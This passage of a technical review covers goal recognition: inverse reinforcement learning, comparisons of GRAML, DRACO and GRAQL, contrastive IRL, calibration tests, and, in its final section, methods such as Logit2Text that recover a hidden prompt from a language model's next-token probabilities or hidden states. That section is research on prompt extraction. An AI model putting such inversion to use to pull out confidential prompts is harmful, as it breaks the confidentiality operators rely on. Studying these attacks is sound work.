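GRAQL is competitive when agents behave as it assumes, but loses much more accuracy than GRAIL when they don't. Cloning scored higher when agents made needless turns than when they didn't, probably by chance, since each score is an average over only ten tasks. In the robot-arm tests, where the observer saw 2 per cent of the trajectory, cloning was the most accurate method when the actions were noisy, and DRACO was among the least accurate.

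Cloning was also the fastest method to train, taking about 5 seconds per goal on the grid, compared with 60 for GAIL, 240 for AIRL and 300 for GRAQL. It does not need a simulator, whereas the two adversarial methods must run their policies in the environment during training. Like GRAQL and DRACO, GRAIL has a fixed list of goals, and adding a goal means collecting demonstrations of it and training another policy.

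### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning goes further than GRAIL's cloning by inferring the reward function behind the behaviour. It needs no list of candidate goals, so it can describe an agent that wants a mixture of things, such as a short walk with some time in the park. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

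The maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, assumes that trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely. In an environment where actions have predictable effects,

p(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)).

Here f(τ) lists the trajectory's features, such as its length and how often it passes through the park, and θ lists their weights in the reward. The sum Z(θ) runs over every possible trajectory τ′. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, so the model assumes no preference beyond the reward.

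To find θ, the method maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

(average features in the demonstrations) − (expected features under p(τ | θ)).

If the demonstrator visits the park more often than the model predicts, the weight on the park, θ, goes up. Suppose three routes lead to the shop, only one of them passes through the park, and the demonstrator takes that one on 80 per cent of walks. When θ is zero, the model gives each route a probability of one-third, so the gradient is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47 and θ rises. It stops rising when exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 2) = 0.80, at θ = log 8, or about 2.08.

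The expected features are easy to compute with three routes, but a real environment may have billions of trajectories. The usual method therefore works out how an agent with the current reward would act in every state and how often it would visit each one. This is a full planning problem, and it forms an inner loop that runs again after every change to θ, so fitting the weights with 100 updates takes 100 rounds of planning. A demonstration from an agent with a different reward requires the whole process again, because the old weights describe the previous agent's reward. AIRL saves time by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy, but it still trains separately for each goal. Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning aims to avoid the inner loop altogether.

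An observer with a short list of goals can skip most of this work. Each goal already has a known reward, so the observer can solve the planning problem once per goal and reuse the solution for every trajectory, as GRAQL does. Amado and colleagues similarly argue that an observer who wants to know only the goal does not need to recover the rewards behind each choice. Elhadad and colleagues add that inverse reinforcement learning normally uses several trajectories from an agent, while goal recognition often has only part of one.

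### Accuracy compared with GRAML

Shamir and Mirsky made the most direct comparison between these methods and a learned inverse model, using GRAML, their network that compares trajectories. They tested it against GRAQL on grids and against DRACO in mazes. For parking and the robot arm, they compared the goal-conditioned versions of GRAML and DRACO. The table shows accuracy when the recogniser is given the first 30 per cent of the trajectory, a scattered 30 per cent, or all of it.

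| Environment | Rival | GRAML / rival, opening 30% | GRAML / rival, scattered 30% | GRAML / rival, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | GRAQL | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| PointMaze | DRACO | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Parking | Goal-conditioned DRACO | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Panda robot arm | Goal-conditioned DRACO | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

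Including the tests at 50 and 70 per cent, GRAML was ahead in 13 of the 28 comparisons. GRAQL was ahead in all seven grid comparisons, by at most 0.08, and DRACO was ahead in five of the seven maze comparisons. GRAML was ahead in six of the seven parking comparisons and five of the seven robot-arm comparisons.

The standard deviations are large, mostly between 0.15 and 0.25 and up to 0.30 in the mazes. They can't measure variation between single cases, because right-or-wrong answers with an average of 0.89 have a standard deviation of 0.31, and the reported value is 0.16. If they measure variation across the five sets of goals in each environment, GRAML's lead of 0.18 in the last parking comparison is less than twice its standard error, and GRAQL's lead of 0.08 on the grids, which combine two environments, is about equal to its standard error. The parking result is still the most convincing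 of the four because GRAML led by at least 0.18 in five conditions, although those conditions share the same goals.

One possible reason for GRAML's lead in parking is that DRACO does not account for how likely the agent was to reach each observed state. Suppose a car starts midway between spaces A and B, and the observer next sees it beside A, braking to avoid a wall. The policies for both spaces would brake there, so comparing actions gives a tie. But a car heading for B would probably not be there. When parts of a trajectory are missing, Bayes' rule includes the probability of reaching each observed state, which DRACO's action-based measures leave out. A network trained on trajectories with gaps can learn to use that evidence. In parking, observing a scattered 30 per cent of the trajectory instead of the first 30 per cent raised GRAML's accuracy by 0.41 and DRACO's by only 0.13. However,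 the same change raised both methods' accuracy by a similar amount for the robot arm, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison also depends on which version of a competing method is used. For the parking task, Shamir and Mirsky did not use the version of DRACO that trains a separate policy for each goal, which needed ten hours to prepare for five goals. That version might have been more accurate, because each policy would have trained on one of the goals to be recognised.

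### What the reported times leave out

Shamir and Mirsky also measured adaptation time, the preparation needed after a new set of goals arrives, and stopped counting at two hours.

| Environment | Rival's adaptation | GRAML's adaptation | Rival's inference | GRAML's inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Over 2 hours | 0 | 0.04 s | 0.03 s |
| PointMaze | Over 2 hours | 0 | 2.56 s | 1.47 s |
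| Parking | Over 2 hours | 36 s | 2.49 s | 2.17 s |
| Panda robot arm | Over 2 hours | 87 s | 2.24 s | 5.29 s |

These figures make GRAML look at least 80 times faster at adapting, partly because they leave out the training it does before the goals arrive. DRACO took ten hours for five parking goals, or two hours per goal. If each of GRAML's five base agents also took two hours to train, GRAML would need ten hours of training before it could recognise any goal, and it would save time only from the sixth goal onwards.

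The two zeros apply only if an expert supplies an example of every new goal. On the grids, preparing several examples for each of five goals without an expert took 18 minutes on average. Shamir and Mirsky describe this as about four times faster than training an agent for every goal, though it is nearly seven times faster than the two-hour limit. In the mazes, the zero excludes the time spent training the expert policy, while DRACO's time includes training of the same kind.

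The adaptation times reported for goal-conditioned DRACO are the hardest to accept. Shamir and Mirsky write that it learns its policy once, in advance, and adapts quickly to new goals, yet they report that it took more than two hours to adapt in both parking and the robot-arm task. Most likely, they counted training DRACO's policy as adaptation but training GRAML's policy as earlier preparation. If both counted as preparation, DRACO would adapt faster than GRAML, because it can score a new goal immediately, while GRAML first has to generate an example trajectory. GC-AURA, which works the same way as goal-conditioned DRACO, recognised new robot-arm goals with no further training.

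GRAQL's two hours may also be due more to the training schedule than to the method. Shamir and Mirsky's larger grid has 13 by 13 squares, including the walls around the border, so GRAQL needs only a small table of at most 484 states (121 squares times four directions to face). In the GRAIL experiments, GRAQL trained in about five minutes per goal on a 9-by-9 grid. DRACO's times in the two papers are not comparable either, because Shamir and Mirsky used an ordinary Intel i7 processor and Nageris and colleagues used a server with a graphics processor.

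### When each strategy pays

Shamir and colleagues divide the total time into domain learning, adaptation and inference, which gives a fairer basis for choosing an approach. When there are only a few goals and they never change, a separate policy for each goal is usually the best choice. These policies are trained only once, were as accurate as GRAML or slightly better on the grids and in the mazes, and do not rely on a network generalising to unseen goals.

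If goals keep changing and a simulator is available, a goal-conditioned policy takes less time overall after a few goals. GRAML's goal-conditioned version trains such a policy, then also trains a second network and generates examples, so it can't save time over using the policy directly. The extra work is worthwhile only where comparing whole trajectories is more accurate, as it seems to be in parking. The version of GRAML with separate agents has a clearer advantage when someone can demonstrate each new goal, because one example is enough and no policy has to generalise.

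Running time also depends on the number of candidate goals. A goal-conditioned policy has to run once for each candidate at each observed step, and GRAML has to process at least one example per candidate. With 10,000 possible destinations, both would be slow compared with a network like GRNet, which makes one pass over the observations and then only adds up its outputs for each candidate.

Most of these methods cannot be trained without a simulator. An observer with recordings of the agents can instead use cloning, which needed seven demonstrations per goal on the grid and 150 for the robot arm. Collecting that many is practical for a few goals that people pursue every day, but not for a new goal.

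## Learning a probability distribution over goals

Most of the recognisers described so far pick one goal from a short list. This can be a poor answer on a roundabout, where cars bound for different exits follow the same arc until they turn off, so an observer can't tell which exit a car halfway round will take. Anschel and Keren (2026) argue in *WoRD* that the observer should keep every plausible exit under consideration until then, so that whoever relies on the observer can put off decisions that depend on the exit. Suppose a car will take the next exit with probability 0.6 and otherwise stay on. A driver waiting to join the roundabout who is told only the best guess, "next exit", will pull out in front of the car four times in ten.

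Probabilities are also easier to revise than a single guess, because an observer can multiply in the evidence from later steps or reweight them if the mix of goals changes.

### Distributions over continuous or very many goals

When the goals form a short list, a softmax gives a probability for each. When the goal is continuous, such as a point on a map, the network has to output a probability density instead. Training still minimises −log q(g | τ), but q(g | τ) is now the density at the true goal.

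The simplest choice is a Gaussian, for which the network outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate. However, a Gaussian has only one peak. Suppose the behaviour fits two destinations equally well, one a kilometre to the west and the other a kilometre to the east. The Gaussian with the lowest expected loss has its mean halfway between them and a standard deviation of one kilometre. Its density is higher at the midpoint, where no agent is going (0.40 per kilometre), than at either destination (0.24 per kilometre).

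A normalising flow can have several peaks. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) uses one to infer the parameters that describe how a driver follows the car in front, and the same design would work for goals. An encoder turns the driver's trajectory, which can have any length, into a fixed list of numbers. The flow then takes Gaussian noise and stretches or squeezes it with an invertible function whose shape depends on that list. In one dimension, if the function turns the noise value z into the goal g, then

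q(g | τ) = φ(z) |dz/dg|,

where φ is the density of the noise. The result is high where the function squeezes the noise together and low where it spreads the noise out.

When goals are discrete but far too numerous to list, such as all possible prompts, a network can predict them one part at a time:

q(g | τ) = Π q(g_i | g_1, …, g_{i−1}, τ).

Suhail and colleagues' inverse model recovers prompts this way, token by token. Predicting a goal's parts in sequence also captures which parts occur together, unlike GRNet's separate outputs. For example, if agents want either facts a and b or facts c and d, a sequential network that has already predicted a can give b a probability of 1.

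### The correction for easy goals

Wantlin and colleagues use goal inference in an imitation method called contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). An agent first practises reaching goals in a simulator. It then receives a single demonstration, infers the demonstrator's goal, and tries to reach it with the policy it has already learned.

As in other maximum-entropy methods, the theory assumes that trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely. If r_g is the reward function of an agent with goal g, the posterior is

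p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp( Σ r_g(s_t, a_t) − log Z_g ).

The partition function Z_g sums the exponential of the total reward over every possible trajectory, weighting each trajectory by how likely the environment is to produce it. It is large for easy goals, which many trajectories satisfy.

Suppose a walker can take any of four routes through a town. All four cross the main square, and one also passes a garden. If the walker's goal is the square, every route earns a reward of 3. If the goal is the garden, the garden route earns 2 and the others earn 0. An observer sees the walker take the garden route. The likelihood of that route under each goal is e^reward divided by Z, the sum of e^reward over all four routes. Z is 4e³, or about 80.3, for the square and e² + 3, or about 10.4, for the garden, so the likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.71. With equal priors, the garden's probability is 0.74. If the walker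 takes any other route, the square's probability is 0.72. Without dividing by Z, the observer would take the garden route as evidence for the square, with a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73, although only a walker going to the garden has a reason to prefer that route.

A related mistake is to infer goals from where an agent spends its time. Wantlin and colleagues point out that a person who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding does not enjoy flights twice as much as weddings. They show that forward-backward (FB) representations, an existing method for imitating from a single demonstration, can make this mistake because the method infers rewards from how often the agent visits each state.

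In the proof, an agent starts in one state and keeps trying to move to a second, where it then stays. Each attempt succeeds half the time. Each later step is discounted by a further factor of γ, so the first state's share of the agent's discounted time is (1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2), which exceeds one-half whenever γ is below 2/3. FB then wrongly infers that the agent prefers the first state, even though the agent could have stayed there and kept trying to leave. This case is artificial because discount factors are usually much closer to 1, but the same error would occur at γ = 0.99 if each attempt to move succeeded less than about 1 per cent of the time.

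### One factor for each step

Computing Z_g would require integrating over every trajectory the agent could take. CIRL avoids this by training a network, q(g | τ), on trajectories that its own policy produces for known goals. These trajectories are samples from the normalised distribution p(τ | g), so the network learns the effect of Z_g without computing it.

One version of the network takes the whole trajectory as input. The other, which Wantlin and colleagues prefer, makes a separate prediction from each state and action and multiplies the predictions together:

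q(g | τ) ∝ Π q(g | s_t, a_t).

This is called a mean-field approximation. A product of sufficiently flexible factors can equal the true posterior, because the exponent in the posterior is a sum over steps, and the prior and Z_g can be divided equally among the steps. The network is small because it uses the same weights at every step. The observer can estimate the goal from a partial trajectory by multiplying only the factors for the steps seen so far.

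In CIRL, each factor is a Gaussian. Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions (one divided by the variance) and averages their means, weighted by precision. If one step suggests a goal at position 2 with a variance of 4, and the next suggests position 5 with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is position 4.4 with a variance of 0.8. However, a product of Gaussians is itself a Gaussian, so this version of CIRL cannot represent an agent that might be going to either of two places. The guarantee that the product includes the true posterior does not hold in that case.

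The inferred distribution over goals may also be overconfident. Wantlin and colleagues' printed formula has an equals sign and no normalising constant. If their code also omits the constant during training, the loss splits into a separate loss for each step, and training fits each factor to the probability of the goal given that step alone. Multiplying these factors then counts the same evidence repeatedly. For example, if an agent's position makes goal A twice as likely as goal B, and the agent stays near that position for ten steps, the product makes A 1,024 times as likely as B.

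### Training the policy and the inverse model together

CIRL has no demonstrations or rewards to learn from during training, so it has to produce its own data. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy tries to reach the most isolated state the agent has visited so far, in 256 to 1,024 simulated environments at once.
2. A critic network learns to distinguish states that the agent reached later in a trajectory from states chosen at random. Its output estimates how much an action raises the chance of reaching a given goal.
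3. The policy moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a small bonus for acting randomly.
4. The inverse model trains to lower −log q(g | τ).

In the fourth step, the theory requires the label to be the goal the policy was trying to reach. But the published pseudocode gives the inverse model the same batch as the critic, in which the goals are states the agent reached later. If the program follows the pseudocode, these are hindsight labels, and they will be wrong whenever the agent missed its goal.

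### The consistency result

Wantlin and colleagues prove that CIRL is consistent, meaning it infers the correct distribution over the demonstrator's goals. The proof starts from the usual objective of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is to make the model's trajectories match the demonstrator's. Because each reward function corresponds to one goal, meeting this objective becomes a matter of inferring goals. The proof then uses the cross-entropy argument that the expected loss is lowest when q equals the true posterior.

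The result depends on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator is trying to reach a goal state and follows the maximum-entropy model.
- The policy is fully trained, so that its trajectories follow the same model.
- Goals are as common among demonstrators as they were in training.
- The inverse model is flexible enough and has enough data.

CIRL's way of choosing goals conflicts with the third assumption, because it favours rarely visited states and there is no reason to expect demonstrators to do the same. An observer who knew both goal distributions could correct for the difference by reweighting, but the training distribution also shifts as the agent explores.

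### Experiments with CIRL

The researchers tested CIRL on simulated robots, including a two-jointed arm (Reacher), an arm that pushes an object (Pusher) and a four-legged walker (Ant). They trained an expert policy on the test goals, sampled 2,000 of those goals, and recorded the expert's demonstrations. The imitation score is the imitator's total reward divided by the expert's.

CIRL scored higher than both baselines in every environment. One baseline finds the demonstrated state most similar to the current one and copies the action taken there. It did adequately in Reacher but scored below 20 per cent in the more complex environments. The other baseline, FB, usually trains on an existing dataset. Here it had to explore without one, which may have lowered its scores.

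Much of CIRL's lead over FB comes from a policy that is better at reaching goals, rather than from better inference of the goal. When both methods took the last demonstrated state as the goal, FB still achieved only a small fraction of CIRL's score. FB improved when given the goal that CIRL had inferred, but it did not catch up.

The multiplied per-step predictions outperformed the whole-trajectory network in every environment. CIRL's score rose when the researchers gave it the true goal. Mistakes in inferring the goal accounted for most of the gap between CIRL and the expert in Pusher, while in Ant most of the gap probably came from practising on the wrong mix of goals. When the researchers expanded the goal to include height and velocity, CIRL also imitated walkers rewarded for running forward or jumping instead of reaching a place, and did so better than FB.

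These results come from one training run per policy. The experts also learned by much the same algorithm as the imitator, which should make their behaviour easier to interpret. The scores depend only on the most probable goal, which CIRL passes to its policy, so they would be the same even if the distribution around that goal were far too narrow.

### Earlier methods: HIPI and skill discovery

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) uses the same posterior as CIRL to recycle an agent's past experience. Its method, Hindsight Inference for Policy Improvement (HIPI), infers which task each old trajectory would have suited best. HIPI works for any set of tasks with known reward functions, whereas ordinary hindsight relabelling works only when the task is to reach a state.

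HIPI infers tasks without training an inverse model. It takes a batch of trajectories and the tasks the agent was attempting, and calculates the reward each trajectory would have earned on each task. It estimates Z for a task by averaging the exponentials of that task's rewards over the batch. For each trajectory, a softmax over reward minus log Z gives the probability of each task, and HIPI draws the trajectory's new label from these probabilities.

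Without Z, the method would assign most of the data to an easy task that gives every trajectory a high reward. The researchers tested this on a simulated running robot by adding a constant to one task's reward. This doesn't affect which trajectories are best for that task. As the constant grew, the version without Z performed worse and worse, while HIPI was unaffected because the constant cancels out.

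In six goal-reaching environments, HIPI learned at least as fast as other relabelling methods. In another test, the researchers removed the task labels from 900 demonstrations of nine manipulation tasks. Imitating the unlabelled data was no better than acting at random, but inferring the labels first gave much higher rewards. An inferred label can be useful for training even if the agent was pursuing a different goal, so these results do not measure how accurately HIPI infers goals.

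Skill-discovery methods used inverse models even earlier. Variational intrinsic control, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), and DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), by Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), train an agent without any external reward. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random code z. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the code from the states that the agent reaches, and the policy earns a reward when the guess is good:

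reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

With four equally common codes, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 0.25, and log 3.6, or about 1.28, if it gives 0.9. The agent therefore learns a distinct behaviour for each code, such as walking in a different direction. In DIAYN the discriminator predicts the code from every state the agent visits, whereas in variational intrinsic control it predicts the code from where the agent ends up.

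The discriminator is an inverse model, but the policy makes the codes easy for it to guess. High accuracy in this setting is therefore weak evidence of how well such a network would recognise the goals of agents that are not rewarded for being understood. The codes also have no meaning outside training, and Wantlin and colleagues note that these methods were not designed for imitating a new demonstration.

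### Weak inverse models as proposers

An inverse model that is usually wrong can still be useful if a forward model checks its guesses. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a grid world with ten blocks. One agent, Alice, wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, which gives 45 possible goals. Another agent, Bob, wants either to help or hinder her but does not know which blocks she wants. To tell whether Bob is helping, an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice is doing. There are 90 combinations of Alice's goal and Bob's, and checking each one requires planning.

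Jha and colleagues trained a network to guess Alice's goal from her actions. It was right only about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for random guessing. Instead of taking its first choice, they drew a few goals from its output and checked each with the planner. Each sampled hypothesis h received the weight

w = p(h, observations) / q(h | observations),

where p comes from the forward model and q from the network. Dividing by q stops the network's preferences from distorting the answer. Suppose the network proposes goal A half the time and goal B a tenth of the time, while the forward model gives them joint probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03. The weights are 0.04 and 0.3. In 100 draws, A appears about 50 times for a total weight of 2, and B appears about 10 times for a total of 3, which restores the forward model's ratio.

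The method was about as accurate with six hypotheses as with all 90, while six hypotheses drawn at random gave much lower accuracy. A few hypotheses are enough because the true goal only has to be among them. If each of the method's draws had a 17 per cent chance of being right, five draws would include the true goal 61 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random draws. The observer can also judge correctly whether Bob is helping without knowing exactly which blocks Alice wants.

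Sampling more than six hypotheses did not improve accuracy, but it brought the probabilities closer to those of exact inference, because the larger sample included other goals that explained the behaviour equally well. An observer who needs reliable probabilities therefore has to check more hypotheses than one who needs only the best guess.

In a second test, the method predicted the next action of drivers at a junction using 9 hypotheses instead of 72, again with about the same accuracy as exact inference. It also did better than a version of ToMnet, which predicted actions directly and never correctly predicted that a driver would honk. But the simulated drivers and builders followed the same forward model that the method used to check its hypotheses, an advantage it would not have with real people. The method also cannot recover the true goal if the network never proposes it.

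### Inferring people's costs and beliefs

A person who throws a beanbag short of the target may believe the target is closer than it is, or may prefer falling short to throwing too far. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) use a series of throws to infer a probability distribution over such beliefs and preferences. They also infer how precisely the person sees and moves.

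The network speeds up the forward model. It takes a person's beliefs, costs and noise levels, along with what they see, and outputs their best action. It is trained to minimize the person's expected cost, so the best actions needn't be known beforehand. A standard sampling algorithm still does the inference, using the network to find which beliefs, costs and noise levels fit the observed actions.

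Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior for 60 trials took 10 seconds. An inverse model would need only one pass, but this approach can handle a different prior or number of trials without retraining. One cost function has an exact formula for the best action. In 100 simulated cases, inference with the network recovered the true characteristics as accurately as inference with the formula.

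In the beanbag problem, a single best guess would leave out other plausible explanations. When Straub and colleagues simulated people who fell short, the posterior included explanations ranging from a strong belief that targets are near to a strong dislike of overshooting. Varying how clearly people could see the target helped separate the two, because beliefs matter more when vision is poor. In simulations with a related cost function that penalises effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of clarity gave more precise estimates than 90 trials at one level.

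The researchers also analysed real data from people throwing beanbags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a given force. For one person in the force task, the inferred belief changed greatly with the assumed type of cost function. For one person in the puck task, the researchers could not tell from the data which cost function fitted best.

### Testing whether the probabilities are right

A distribution over goals is calibrated if goals given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be the true goal 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Accuracy does not measure this. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two exits, an observer who always says 50–50 and one who always says 95–5 will both guess the right exit half the time, but only the first is calibrated.

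The Brier score distinguishes the 50–50 observer from the 95–5 observer. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the true goal counts as 1 and the others as 0, so lower is better. The 50–50 observer always scores 0.5. The 95–5 observer scores 0.005 when right and 1.805 when wrong, which averages 0.905 if it is right half the time.

Anschel and Keren used the Brier score and three other measures to compare goal recognisers on recordings of vehicles at roundabouts and pedestrians at junctions. The classifier is a recurrent network with a softmax output. The particle filter simulates many possible movements with a hand-written model. WoRD learns a forward model from recorded trajectories and inverts it with Bayes' rule. The table's fourth column is the average probability given to the true goal in the worst tenth of cases, and the last column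 is the reported rate at which a recogniser gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92.

| Recogniser | Correct (%) | Brier score | True goal, worst 10% | Confidently wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: classifier | 63.4 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 48.4 |
| Vehicles: particle filter | 62.7 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 24.7 |
| Vehicles: WoRD | 71.3 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 14.1 |
| Pedestrians: classifier | 57.1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 51.2 |
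| Pedestrians: particle filter | 54.2 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 28.6 |
| Pedestrians: WoRD | 65.7 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 17.0 |

The figures in the last column cannot be shares of all the moments tested, although Anschel and Keren describe them that way. A classifier that is right 63.4 per cent of the time can be confidently wrong at most 36.6 per cent of the time, not 48.4 per cent. The figures might instead be shares of each recogniser's mistakes. The Brier scores and the worst-case probabilities do not have this problem, and they also favour WoRD.

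Anschel and Keren attribute the classifier's overconfidence to cross-entropy training. A shortage of data and testing at locations absent from training are more likely causes, because the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. In a simulation where paths to different goals separate early, the classifier was 88.4 per cent accurate and WoRD was 84.6 per cent.

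WoRD's probabilities may be cautious partly because it takes a shortcut when scoring goals. For each candidate goal, it generates 50 trajectories, steers them towards the observed path, and scores the goal by how closely they match that path. Bayes' rule requires trajectories generated without using the observations. Steering makes even an unlikely goal seem to fit, which tends to even out the probabilities.

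When the goal is a continuous quantity, simulation-based calibration offers a more direct test. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), it has four steps:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Run the forward model to produce an observation.
3. Draw 1,000 samples from the network's posterior for that observation.
4. Find the rank of the true value among the samples.

Over many repetitions, the true value should take every rank from 1 to 1,001 equally often. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value will rank near the top or bottom too often. A related check is coverage, which is how often, say, a 90 per cent interval contains the true value. In a test with 200 simulated oscillators, coverage was slightly too low, so the posteriors were a little overconfident.

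Overconfident posteriors are a common problem. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) reports that standard methods can produce them unless researchers take special care. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) points out that a good average log score does not guarantee calibration. A network can earn a high average by being very precise in most cases and badly wrong in a few. The paper adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss.

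A network that ignored the behaviour and always returned the prior would pass the rank test, so researchers also need to check that the posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. The test cannot detect miscalibration on agents that behave differently from the forward model, because that model generates both the training and the test data.

Recorded behaviour with known goals can help calibrate these probabilities. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that infers which target a person is steering a cursor towards. It adjusts its probabilities by isotonic regression, which uses held-out examples to learn how often the predicted goal is correct at each level of confidence. If goals rated at 0.9 are correct only 70 per cent of the time, the method lowers 0.9 to 0.7. It never reverses the order of two confidence levels,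 so it cannot correct a network that is more confident when it is wrong.

All these tests assume that the true goal is among the observer's candidates. Anschel and Keren removed it in 200 simulated episodes, leaving three wrong candidates. A recogniser based on Kalman filters, which track one estimated path per goal, gave almost all the probability to a wrong goal in every episode. WoRD gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.9 in only 3 per cent of episodes, but its average confidence in its first choice was still 0.80.

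## Recovering a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2. The program running the model then picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most probable one, and adds it to the text. Because the text so far includes the prompt, every prediction depends on the prompt. An inverse model can learn to infer a prompt the observer cannot see from these predictions.

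To predict the next token, the model first condenses the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of D numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). It then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get each token's score, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the logarithm of each probability is that token's log-probability.

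The hidden prompt takes the place of the goal, but it often contains more, such as a passage to correct or a list of permitted answers, which the inverse model also has to recover. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording also count as distinct. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, so no observer can list them all.

The observer here has much better evidence than someone watching an agent, who usually sees only the action it took, because the observer sees the probability of every action it might have taken. In the earlier example with two goals, a single left turn raises the probability of goal A to 0.82. An observer who could see that the agent had a 0.9 chance of turning left would know that the goal was A, because under B the chance is 0.2.

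### Traces of the prompt in one prediction

A model's next-token probabilities can retain traces of much earlier words, even though the model needs only a little of the text to predict the next token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Model Inversion* using 100 texts from Wikipedia. They replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's predictions before and after the change, at increasing distances from the word. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions can fall to zero while many of the stored digits still differ. Because the divergence depends mostly on the probable tokens, much of the trace must lie in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose.

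*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. Exceptions require specially chosen weights, such as identical embeddings for two tokens. The researchers also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same.

An observer who has the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in the prompt can recover the prompt by search. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm tries tokens at each position in turn until the model reproduces the observed state. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 without error, in 28 seconds on average. With the same kind of access, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered up to 97.5 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly. Neither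 method trains an inverse model, and neither works for an observer who sees only the predictions that follow the prompt, because that observer has no hidden states to check tokens against.

Recovering text from the last hidden state alone is much harder. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network that recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages from Wikipedia. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) used a stricter measure, which counts a token only if it is in the right position. On varied web text, a trained decoder recovered about 35 per cent of tokens from 16-token passages and 5 per cent from 512-token ones, which is hardly better than the result for a network that had never learned any language. Mathematical text, which is less varied, was easier to recover. The proof that different prompts produce distinct hidden states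 therefore doesn't mean that a network that is practical to train can find the prompt. Short prompts of familiar kinds are the most likely to be recovered, and researchers have mostly tested these.

### Logit2Text

Morris and colleagues built the first inverse model for this task, and later papers call the model Logit2Text. It takes the probabilities from the single step immediately after the prompt and outputs the prompt. The inverse model is T5-base, a pretrained language model with 222 million parameters. T5 is an encoder-decoder, meaning that one half processes an input sequence and the other half generates an output sequence from it. Its input is normally a sequence of words, each represented by 768 numbers, so the researchers had to convert the probabilities into that form.

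1. They take the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities.
2. They cut this list into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, filling up the last piece with zeros.
3. A small network for each piece turns it into a pseudo-embedding, a list of 768 numbers that T5 can process as if it were a word.
4. The encoder processes the 42 pseudo-embeddings, and the decoder writes the prompt one token at a time.

Morris and colleagues decided against reducing the whole vector to a single list of 768 numbers, which would have been simpler, because they expected it to lose too much information.

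Logit2Text was trained on about two million instructions and tested on others from the same collection. It recovered 26.6 per cent of prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2, which was trained only to predict text, and 23.4 per cent from Llama 2 Chat, which was trained further to answer requests. An inverse model trained on one sampled response instead of the probabilities recovered no prompts exactly, and neither did GPT-4 when given worked examples and the most probable tokens.

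The mistakes are usually plausible. Logit2Text turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize into one of the same form about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It also turned a question about how workplace policies reduce unconscious bias into one about how unconscious bias affects workplace policies. This reverses cause and effect, yet the two versions have a token F1 of about 65 out of 100, counting whole words. Token F1 ignores word order, so a fairly high score doesn't guarantee that the recovered prompt has the right meaning.

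To find out which probabilities matter, Morris and colleagues replaced some of them with an average value. Recovery was poor unless almost the whole vector was intact, although the most probable tokens were more useful than the rest. This fits the synonym test, but an inverse model trained on complete vectors may also perform poorly on altered ones, whatever information they still contain. The size of the target model made little difference. Inverting GPT-2 models of different sizes gave results within one point of each other on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases.

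### Compressing the probabilities

Logit2Text uses only one step, partly because each step adds another 32,000 numbers. Nazir and colleagues' method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), can use more steps because it compresses each one. The logits are W times h, so all 32,000 depend on only the 4,096 numbers in h, and most of the logits are redundant to an observer. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) describes this dependence as a limit on what language models can express, since a model with a small hidden state cannot produce every possible pattern of predictions.

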